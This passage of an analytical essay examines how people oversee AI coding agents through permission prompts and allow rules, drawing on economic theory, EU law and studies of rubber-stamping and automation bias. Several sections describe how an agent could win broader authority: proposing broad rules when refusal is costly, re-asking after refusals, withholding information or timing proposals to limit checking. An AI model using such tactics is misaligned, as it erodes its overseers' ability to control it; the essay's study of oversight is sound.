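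Urgency has a similar effect. In another version of the model, every day spent investigating delays the project and its profits. The principal investigates for less time when the project has a short useful life, and if α is high enough she approves it immediately. But if checking costs the same whatever is at stake, the principal checks more when B is larger. The worked cases don't show this because their cost function makes checking more expensive in proportion to B, so the stakes cancel out.

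It is hard to tell from records who has real authority. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their agents, but warn that agents who expect a refusal may not make the proposal. An approval rate of 98% could therefore come from a user who never reads prompts or from an agent that asks only for reasonable things. The detection rate, the share of harmful requests that people refuse, is closer to E.

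### Take-it-or-leave-it proposals

An informed principal in that model gets her way because she can choose any project. A confirmer who can only accept or refuse may not get their way, even with perfect information. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) show why in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, using local referendums on public spending. An official who wants the largest budget that will pass makes a proposal, and the voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level set by law, the status quo.

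The same reasoning applies to a single confirmer and a scale of autonomy. Suppose the confirmer's ideal level is 3, the status quo is 0, and the confirmer dislikes a level in proportion to its distance from 3. If they refuse a proposal, the level stays at 0, three steps from their ideal. A level of 6 is also three steps away, so they are no worse off accepting it, and they will accept any proposal up to 6. An agent that wants as much autonomy as possible proposes 6 and gets twice the level the confirmer wanted.

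If the status quo is 2, refusal leaves the confirmer only one step below their ideal, so they accept nothing above 4. At a status quo of 3 or more, they refuse every increase. These exact numbers depend on symmetric preferences, but Romer and Rosenthal assume only that a voter likes a budget less the further it moves from their ideal in either direction. If the confirmer minds each step of excess autonomy twice as much as each step of shortfall, the limit with a status quo of 0 drops from 6 to 4.5, still well above their ideal of 3.

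The worse the fallback, the more a proposer can get. For a coding agent, the fallback is usually the recurring prompt. A user who finds it annoying enough may accept a rule for every `git` command, even though they would have preferred one that covers only `git log`. Accepting would be the right choice by the user's own preferences, but it would still give the agent more authority than they wanted to give.

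Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing their theory on school districts in Oregon. How much a district could raise without a vote depended on its tax base in 1916, and some districts had to ask voters to approve almost everything. If the theory is right, those districts should spend more than otherwise similar ones with a large 1916 base, because their voters faced a worse result if they rejected a proposal. If competition between proposals gave voters what they wanted, the 1916 base should make no difference.

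The theory also complicates the usual advice to let permissions expire. In the 1970s, the US Congress considered laws requiring agencies to justify their programmes' budgets from zero every five years. Romer and Rosenthal thought this could strengthen the agencies, since legislators who could not accept a zero budget for an essential programme might have to accept a large one. Similarly, when an allow rule expires, the user returns to constant prompts just as the agent asks for a renewal. Expiry still removes forgotten permissions, so I would keep it, but it is safer when the user can tolerate the fallback.

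A sandbox can make it easier for the user to refuse a broad proposal. If an agent can already edit the project and run harmless commands without asking, the status quo is perhaps 2 instead of 0, and the user loses little by refusing. Romer and Rosenthal reach the same surprising result for taxes, where voters may be better off if the official can raise a modest amount without asking them.

The proposer has no advantage if the confirmer can amend the proposal effortlessly. A confirmer who prefers 3 can change a proposal of 6 to 3, whatever the status quo. Users of Codex and Claude Code can do this in a sense, because they can edit the rules themselves, but they have to leave the task and get the notation right. If a user dislikes that as much as being one step from their preferred level, a proposal of 4 passes even though they could have written 3. Amending also requires knowing which narrower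 rule would be enough. A user who doesn't know may end up relying on the system's recommendation, which is the problem Aghion and Tirole describe.

### Must authority ratchet upward?

An accepted rule stays in force, so it becomes part of the status quo for the next proposal. Under Romer and Rosenthal's assumptions, the agent's authority does not keep rising as a result. Suppose the agent proposes 6 and gets it. The status quo is now above the confirmer's ideal of 3, so the confirmer refuses any further increase. The agent gets less by asking in small steps. Once the confirmer has accepted 2, they will go no higher than 4, and from 4 they will accept no increase.

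This extends a theory of a single vote further than the 1978 paper did. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) considered how an official might exploit a sequence of elections. But with one confirmer who has a fixed ideal level of authority and makes no mistakes, authority rises once and then stops. A continuing ratchet needs lasting grants, rare withdrawals, and something that leads to further approvals.

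The confirmer's ideal may move. If it is always one step above what the agent can do now, the agent can go from 0 to 2, then to 4, 6 and 8, with the confirmer willingly approving each move. This may be reasonable, since a user who has seen an agent do good work for six months is right to give it more authority. But it is a problem if the ideal rises only because the user has become accustomed to the current level, and a log of approvals looks the same in both cases.

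Mistakes can also ratchet up an agent's authority if it can repeat a request after a refusal. Suppose a user correctly refuses an excessive rule 95% of the time, and the agent proposes it again whenever it meets the same obstacle. If each answer is independent, the chance that the user has accepted the rule at least once is 1 − 0.95ⁿ after n requests, or 64% after 20. One mistaken acceptance overrides all the earlier refusals, because the rule then stays in place and the agent has no reason to ask again.

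Regular review limits this ratchet. If an excessive rule has a 5% chance each week of being accepted when it is absent and a 45% chance of being removed when it is present, it will be in force about 10% of the time in the long run. Users can remove rules, so the software doesn't make the ratchet inevitable, but Wang and colleagues' review of agent products suggests that the removal rate is often close to zero.

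Finally, a user who judges each rule separately may miss a danger that arises only when rules are combined. A rule that lets an agent read customer records may be harmless, and so may one that lets it post to an outside website, but together they let it leak the records. Armesto and Kolb give the example of an institution that lets a person draft payment instructions and approve payments, but never both for the same payment, a restriction that a single scale from 0 to 6 cannot represent.

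### Does a software agent have interests?

Romer and Rosenthal's official wants a large budget, and Aghion and Tirole's agent gets a private benefit from its favourite project. It is far from clear that a language model wants authority in a comparable way, but much of the theory doesn't depend on whether it does. Fama and Jensen's argument for separation applies to any decision-maker who doesn't bear the losses. The formula for E depends on how well the agent's proposals suit the principal, whatever the reason for any mismatch.

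The agenda-setter result depends on proposals that tend to be broad. OpenAI's instructions to Codex favour reusable rules, which can produce this tendency without the model wanting anything. The proposals may then serve the interests of the developer, who wrote the instructions, or of the user, who also wants fewer interruptions.

Results that depend on the agent anticipating the principal's behaviour are less likely to hold for trained models. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent who expects the principal to overrule it puts less effort into finding projects. Checking therefore discourages initiative, and the principal may gain from having less time to check. The model also implies that a firm should give its managers slightly too many subordinates, because an overloaded manager cannot interfere much. There is no obvious reason why a trained model would draft worse rules for an attentive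 user. If it doesn't, this reason for checking less disappears, and users of software agents should probably check more than the theory implies for human agents.

The same theory predicts that some agents will withhold information from the principal. Let β be the share of its maximum benefit that the agent can expect when the principal picks the project. A subordinate agent gains by sharing information that makes checking easier only if β is greater than e, so a highly competent agent whose interests diverge from the principal's would rather leave her uninformed. Aghion and Tirole also suggest that an agent might delay proposing a project the principal would dislike until she has little time to investigate it. Training that rewards finished tasks could conceivably teach a model similar habits, but whether it does is an empirical question.

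A coding agent may have more power than Romer and Rosenthal's official in one respect. They assume that the law fixes the fallback and the official cannot change it. A coding agent partly determines how unpleasant it is for the user to refuse a broad rule, because its choice of commands affects how many prompts the user sees. Splitting its work into dozens of small, unfamiliar commands makes the rule more attractive, even if the agent doesn't intend this.

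### When the law treats a recommendation as the decision

Courts have faced the same question about people and recommendations. *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in case C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the details and weightings as trade secrets. It said its business partners made the actual decisions.

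Article 22(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA's defence amounted to an argument from formal authority, since the bank had the right to lend regardless of the score.

The Court ruled against that defence on 7 December 2023. It held that the term "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a credit score. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, and the score significantly affected the applicant because lenders drew "strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost all consumer loan applications when the score was insufficient. The Court concluded that producing a score that plays such a determining role is itself an automated decision.

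The CJEU also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its score, and the bank generally could not, because it didn't have the information. Companies could then avoid the law by dividing the process between them. Under the ruling, this kind of scoring is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

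This is close to a legal test of real authority, though a rough one. As the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) noted, the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders use the scores. The Court did not say how often a person must depart from a recommendation before they no longer count as drawing strongly on it. It also did not have to consider a lender who investigates every application and usually agrees with the score. Aghion and Tirole's warning about counting refusals applies here too, because a high rate of agreement could result from good recommendations or from a lack of scrutiny.

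Article 22 protects people from automated decisions that significantly affect them, so the ruling would not normally cover an accepted permission rule that lets an agent run a project's tests. The ruling could matter if a company gave an agent standing authority to reject loan or job applicants, or had an employee approve the agent's recommendations as a formality.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people should be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking it. An "approve" button might not satisfy these requirements if the person pressing it had no practical way to judge the recommendation.

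These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, amended the AI Act, including its timetable. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new timetable covers Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, which include Article 14 (section 2). Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems used in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products.

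The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026. An ordinary coding agent would not usually count as high-risk, so Article 14 probably won't affect most permission prompts. Where it does apply, it sets no minimum detection rate, so somebody will still have to judge whether a system's overseers catch enough of its bad recommendations.

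## How carefully people check permission requests

In an experiment, 1,053 testers refused 13.6% of a coding agent's dangerous requests.

Many developers blame rubber-stamping on habituation, the fading of attention to a prompt that keeps recurring. Habituation develops over time and can lead to rubber-stamping, which describes how someone makes a single decision. But a user in a hurry can rubber-stamp the very first prompt, and so can a user who reads every word of a command but can't tell what it will do. Showing fewer prompts should reduce habituation, but it won't help someone who can't tell a good request from a bad one.

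### One dangerous command per session

The 13.6% figure comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published on 7 August 2026. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

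Only 143 testers refused a dangerous command. With a sample this large, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The decline looks like habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so Anthropic was comparing different people at different points. People who click through prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts in a session, which would exaggerate the decline. Even if habituation explains the whole drop from 17% to 5%, about 83% of testers who saw the dangerous command early still approved it. Unless they arrived already habituated from other work, most of the failures have another cause.

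It is hard to say whether people are more careful in real work. The testers had little to lose, and someone who would never let an agent delete their own files might not mind losing a vendor's. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual.

The altered text could also have made testers either more or less likely to reject the command than they would be in real use. The experimenters chose the command, so it may have been unrelated to the task, and an unrelated command should be easier to notice than a harmful one that fits the task, as real dangerous requests often do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that was asked to "clean up old branches" and tried to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. But a tester who saw a command that made no sense might also have assumed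 that the test software was faulty and clicked "yes".

The experiment is strong evidence that people often approve prompts they haven't examined carefully, but weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work. Anthropic published it to support making automated review the default, and doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands.

In a smaller study, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 actions each, half of them unsafe. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action refused 45% of the unsafe actions and 8.3% of the harmless ones. Another 20 also saw the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. They refused 67.5% of the unsafe actions and 12.5% of the harmless ones, but their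 median decision took 38.6 seconds, compared with 16.3 for the first group.

Even with the conventional prompt, these volunteers caught a much larger share of unsafe actions than Anthropic's testers, although two thirds of those actions could only be recognised as unsafe from what the agent had done earlier. The most likely reason is that half of the requests were unsafe, which gave the volunteers good reason to keep reading them. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation may become the main danger when violations are rare, so 45% is probably closer to what people can do when they expect unsafe requests than to what they ordinarily do.

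### Why an approval rate cannot measure care

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, having reported 93% in its earlier post. Neither figure shows how carefully users read the prompts, as Aghion and Tirole's warning about counting refusals implies.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous:

| How the reviewer behaves | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
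| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catches 13.6% of dangerous requests and refuses nothing else | 1.36 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Catches 89% of dangerous requests and refuses nothing else | 8.9 | 0 | 99.1% |
| Refuses one request in ten at random | 1 | 99 | 90% |

Of ten dangerous commands, a reviewer who catches 13.6% lets through more than eight. One who catches 89%, as Anthropic's automated reviewer did in the same experiment, lets through about one. Their approval rates differ by less than one percentage point. The reviewer who refuses at random looks strictest by approval rate but catches the fewest dangerous commands.

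The detection rate distinguishes these reviewers because it counts only dangerous requests. It should be read alongside the rate of mistaken refusals, since a person who refuses every request would catch all the dangerous ones but make the agent useless. The detection rate is also hard to measure in everyday use because nobody has a complete list of the dangerous requests, so researchers plant some, much as Weber and Taneja recommend planting checks for the people who review an agent's work.

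Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of its permission prompts. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that users examine plans more closely, which may well be true. But users can dislike a plan for many reasons, and rejecting it is a normal way to get a better one, whereas a request to run the tests is nearly always acceptable. Users who read both with equal care would probably still reject plans far more often.

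Changes in approval rates over time are also hard to interpret. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second half. They left 22% fewer comments on the code in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months in the same projects.

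Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, because reviewers whose trust was justified would approve more but look just as closely. But comments mostly show what reviewers had to say, not how closely they looked, and better code would attract fewer comments. Developers updated the agents during the period, and the study didn't measure code quality. The rise followed each reviewer's experience more closely than calendar time, which counts somewhat against improved agents as the explanation. But reviewers who learned from experience that an agent was reliable would produce the same pattern.

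### What a careful reader can see

The danger in Anthropic's experiment was visible in the command, but often it isn't. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which is normally used to delete the output of an earlier build and rebuild the program. Its effect depends on files in the project, so it can be harmless in one folder and destructive in another. An approver who sees only the text of the command cannot tell these cases apart, however carefully they read it.

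In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) found this problem in real incidents. They analysed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 in which agents damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. The user's review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information (some reports involved both). One such prompt was for `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever code the file contains.

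People are more likely to report disasters than uneventful approvals, so these numbers don't show how often prompts fail. The two causes may be connected. Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent, uninformative prompts lead users to allow everything. This seems plausible, since a person who learns nothing from reading a prompt has little reason to read the next one.

### What developers say about their own checking

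Survey evidence also suggests that many developers don't always check permission requests closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers who use coding agents about seven kinds of action. They found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review, by their own account. The share was 36% for using the internet or other connected services, and 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files.

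Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were hardly more careful about its actions. Among them, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. Code review may not prompt people to think about actions, because a command can leak a password without changing the code.

Among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show why, but it gives little support to the idea that warning people about incidents will make them read prompts.

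Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is direct, though self-reported, evidence of habituation.

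In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges. But most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. People may overstate how careful they are. Or they may read closely when they notice that a request is destructive, but miss some of these requests because they are skimming.

The interviews show why people may repeatedly approve requests for reasons other than trust. One practitioner worried about permissions at first, but after seeing many similar requests "stopped caring". Another often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish something. A third read the requests and found it exhausting.

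Salerno and colleagues warn against treating a person's repeated approvals as a sign of what they want to allow in the future. Claude Code's `/fewer-permission-prompts` risks doing this when it drafts allow rules from past sessions.

Past decisions can be a good guide if people made them deliberately. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people what personal data an agent should be able to share in various imagined situations. People's preferences were fairly consistent within each kind of situation, and a model trained on their answers predicted their decisions with 85.1% accuracy. But the cases were hypothetical, and no task was stalled until they answered. A model that perfectly predicted a tired developer's approvals would reproduce the developer's mistakes.

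### The standing grants people make

Most of this evidence concerns one-off approvals. People might take more care over a lasting decision, but the rules on their computers don't suggest they do.

Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created an allow rule for shell commands, a share that was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters (programs that run code) such as `python` or `node`, which are almost as broad. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with an allow rule. In the first case, nearly everyone with a rule had given the agent practically unlimited use of the shell, and in the second, about a quarter of active users had.

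About 62% of users had also reduced the number of prompts by using bypass mode, which turns prompts off, or by choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command. Some 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

None of these figures measures how often users accept a rule that the agent proposes. Users may have written many of the allow rules themselves, and the 62% combines accepted proposals with bypass mode. A broad rule can also be reasonable, for instance on a disposable machine that holds nothing of value. Still, so many users are unlikely to have such a machine, and Anthropic considers the interpreter rules dangerous enough that it ignores them when its classifier reviews actions.

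OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a "sizable minority" of internal Codex users allowed every command that begins with `python`. One user had a permanent rule for `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another Codex session with its safeguards turned off. These users probably understood the risks, since they work at the company that makes Codex. Trębacz and colleagues blame frustration with restrictions that often interrupt people for ordinary network requests and simple scripts.

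An example from Zhong and colleagues shows how a small request can lead to a broad rule. A user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. The permission prompt showed a line of shell code that checked whether the file existed, made the edit and searched for the result. It also included an option to allow `sed -i`, a command that edits files directly, without asking again. That rule would let the agent edit any file the user's account could change.

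None of these studies directly tested how well people check standing grants, which would mean planting excessive rules among an agent's proposals and counting how many people refused them.

### When users write the rules in advance

People who accept broad rules to stop the interruptions might choose better ones before the agent starts work. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested rules written in advance in a study of 113 people who did not work in software. All of them supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of email, travel and banking. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading private messages.

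Yan compared three permission designs. In the first, participants approved or refused every action. In the second, an automated reviewer allowed eight actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. In the third, participants wrote rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically, but none of them were overreach.

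| | Approval of every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on permissions | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

Participants with rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than participants asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with automated review was less certain and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts, but the saving in total time was too small to be reliable.

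The rules blocked so little because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. As a result, 199 of the 245 cases of overreach led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. Only 15 cases ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

It isn't clear why people with rules approved more of these prompts than people without them. Part of the reason is selection. Anyone who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, so a larger share of the prompts went to permissive participants. But selection can't explain the overall result, because that result also counts the actions stopped by "never" rules as blocked. Perhaps people who had set rules felt protected and looked less closely at the remaining prompts, but Yan did not test this. Participants felt similarly in control under all three designs.

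Choosing "ask" was understandable, because participants didn't know what the assistant would do and a "never" rule could have blocked something they needed. "Never" rules did stop 11 necessary actions. But an "ask" rule only prevents overreach if the person refuses the request. Of the prompts that involved overreach, 56 were for actions that the participant had said before the simulation the assistant should never take. Participants still approved 24 of them.

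Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted any action outside the assigned tasks as overreach, including calling the airport to confirm a flight. All 31 participants who saw this action under an "ask" rule approved it, and they may have been glad of the help. That seems less likely for the 17 of 29 who approved permanently deleting an old timesheet, although the timesheet wasn't really theirs.

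The participants were much more reluctant than Claude Code users to give permission in advance. The comparison is rough because the people and tasks were different. The participants also chose their rules before any prompt had interrupted them, whereas coding agents offer rules when the user is waiting for work to continue. Romer and Rosenthal's theory predicts this kind of difference, because people accept broader proposals when refusal leaves them worse off.

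### The case for approving quickly

A user who approves most prompts after a glance may be making a sensible choice, because checking takes time and, as Anthropic accepts, most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. In Hossain and colleagues' results, the fuller prompt added about 22 seconds to the median decision compared with the conventional one, and raised the detection rate by 22.5 percentage points. Over 1,000 requests, the extra time would be roughly six hours.

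If 10 of the 1,000 requests are dangerous, the extra care catches about two more of them and takes nearly three hours for each. If only one is dangerous, it takes more than 27 hours for each additional dangerous request caught. It may be worth spending three hours to save a company's database, but not a scratch folder that the user can easily restore. The real time is probably longer, because people who rarely see a dangerous request are unlikely to catch as many as these volunteers did.

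Experienced users may also supervise agents differently. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic usage data showing that new Claude Code users let about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. Stepping in can correct a mistaken approach, but it can't undo the leak of a password. Among the reports Zhong and colleagues studied that showed whether the damage was recoverable, 40% involved some permanent loss.

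Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands, which suggests that many people often miss obvious dangers when they check quickly. This weakens the case for quick approval, which also assumes that a glance is enough to catch such dangers.

The same reasoning about time supports checking standing grants much more carefully than single commands. A user who spends 20 extra seconds checking one command benefits once, while spending them on a rule that will cover 500 later commands adds only 0.04 seconds per command. That time is wasted if the prompt doesn't show what the rule would allow.

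## Automation bias: deferring to a machine's recommendation

A permission request is also a recommendation, since it implies that the command or rule is a sensible next step. A person may read the request properly, have good reason to doubt it and still approve it because a machine suggested it.

Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output as a shortcut instead of looking for evidence and weighing it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes an established description of it as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing".

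The shortcut can fail in two ways. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation without checking it, or even though other information contradicts it, such as when a user accepts an overly broad rule because the agent proposed it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, such as when a user overlooks a leaked password because no prompt appeared.

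Unlike habituation, which needs repetition, automation bias can affect how a person responds to the first recommendation they see. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people's reliance on a language model tended to be high from the start and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. This may partly explain why many of Anthropic's testers approved the planted command even early in a session, before the refusal rate fell.

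Automation bias also differs from justified trust. If a machine is right more often than its user and the user has no way to check it, following it is the best policy, and the user will sometimes be wrong without being biased. The user is biased when they follow the machine even though better evidence is easily available. An experiment can show this bias clearly only if it gives people a reliable way to check the machine.

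### The flight simulator experiments

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, gives the details. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had the aid, which announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could make mistakes, but said the gauges and map were always right.

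There were 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Events missed, of the six the aid didn't announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 (65%) | None given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

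The unaided students hardly ever missed the six unannounced events, so the events were easy to notice for anyone watching the instruments. The students' responses to the wrong instructions are even stronger evidence of bias, because the instruments that contradicted the instructions were on the same screen and the students knew which to trust.

The students with the aid underestimated it, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. But those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds. A user can therefore sincerely say that they don't trust an agent very much and still follow its suggestions.

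The aid still improved the total score. It led to about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 events where it failed. On these figures, the aid is worth having unless an error on one of those 12 events is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an error on an ordinary one. If approving a permission prompt could delete a database, the ratio could be in the thousands.

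Professional pilots also made errors of commission. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. Although the pilots had just been reminded that five other indicators could confirm a fire, virtually all of them shut down an engine. The same pilots later wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

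Skitka's report also covers a follow-up with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. On average they followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Adding a second person or putting the word "Verify" on every instruction made no difference, and telling people that they must verify each instruction did not measurably help. Students who were taught about both kinds of error followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59) than those with ordinary training (3.84), but they missed just as many unannounced events.

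*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises two later reviews. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military, and attributed automation bias to how people divide their attention. Goddard and colleagues (2012) systematically reviewed research on automated advice, mainly for clinicians, and concluded that relying on it too heavily can lead people to adopt wrong judgements. If attention is the main cause, users of coding agents should be quite vulnerable, because many are doing something else when the prompt appears.

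According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 study, highly accurate automation increases automation bias, so people are less able to catch the failures that remain. The paper also describes people who opened information showing the advice was wrong and followed the advice anyway. A record that a user expanded a prompt to see the full command is therefore weak evidence that they took it in.

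### Experiments with newer advisers

The four experiments by Jones and colleagues tested advice from a language model in conversation. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, so some participants had an adviser that was always right and others one that was always wrong.

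When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the accurate model persuaded them 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants had apparently learned nothing about whether their model was reliable, even after several short conversations with it.

These results fit a strict definition of automation bias only loosely, because deferring to a fluent adviser was not unreasonable. The questions were hard enough that students in a preliminary test got just 47% right, and participants were not allowed to look anything up. The experiments do show clearly how much people depend on feedback to learn when an adviser is wrong.

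Specialists can also defer to wrong recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The review found no study that had directly tested whether language models make the bias worse, though their confident prose gives some reason to expect it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians showed automation bias when a language model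 gave them wrong advice.

Other recent experiments found much less bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the proportion of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, and then saw advice from an AI system. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement. In another 29, correct advice led them to fix a mistake. Time pressure didn't make reversals to a wrong answer more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

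Kahn and colleagues gave an aircraft identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young members of the public who had done it three years earlier. Each person made a choice, saw a recommendation and could then change their mind. Cadets changed their answer to follow wrong advice they believed came from an AI in 3.9% of their trials, and the public did so in 9.0% of theirs. People rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

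The percentages from the pathologists and the cadets are not comparable with Skitka's 65% because they are shares of all cases, including those in which the advice was correct. The rate when the advice was wrong must be higher. Both studies also had people commit to an answer before they saw the advice, which users of coding agents almost never do. The public did little better than chance in the practice round of the aircraft task (52%, against the cadets' 77%), and many of them therefore had no strong judgement of their own.

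*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports probably the most encouraging result, from a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model. General cardiologists judged that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant hallucinations (invented details). They usually spotted these, and assessments contained fewer errors overall with the model's help than without it. However, many of the hallucinations were mild, and some concerned scan findings that a cardiologist could check against the record.

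Expertise and a real stake in the task seem to explain much of the variation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four had used experts on tasks from their own field, while several of the nine had paid online workers to judge matters they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025) found that the bias in diagnosing ear infections was strongest among medical students and absent among doctors with at least 11 years' experience. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar benefit from training in breast imaging, but it included only about 20 trainee radiologists.

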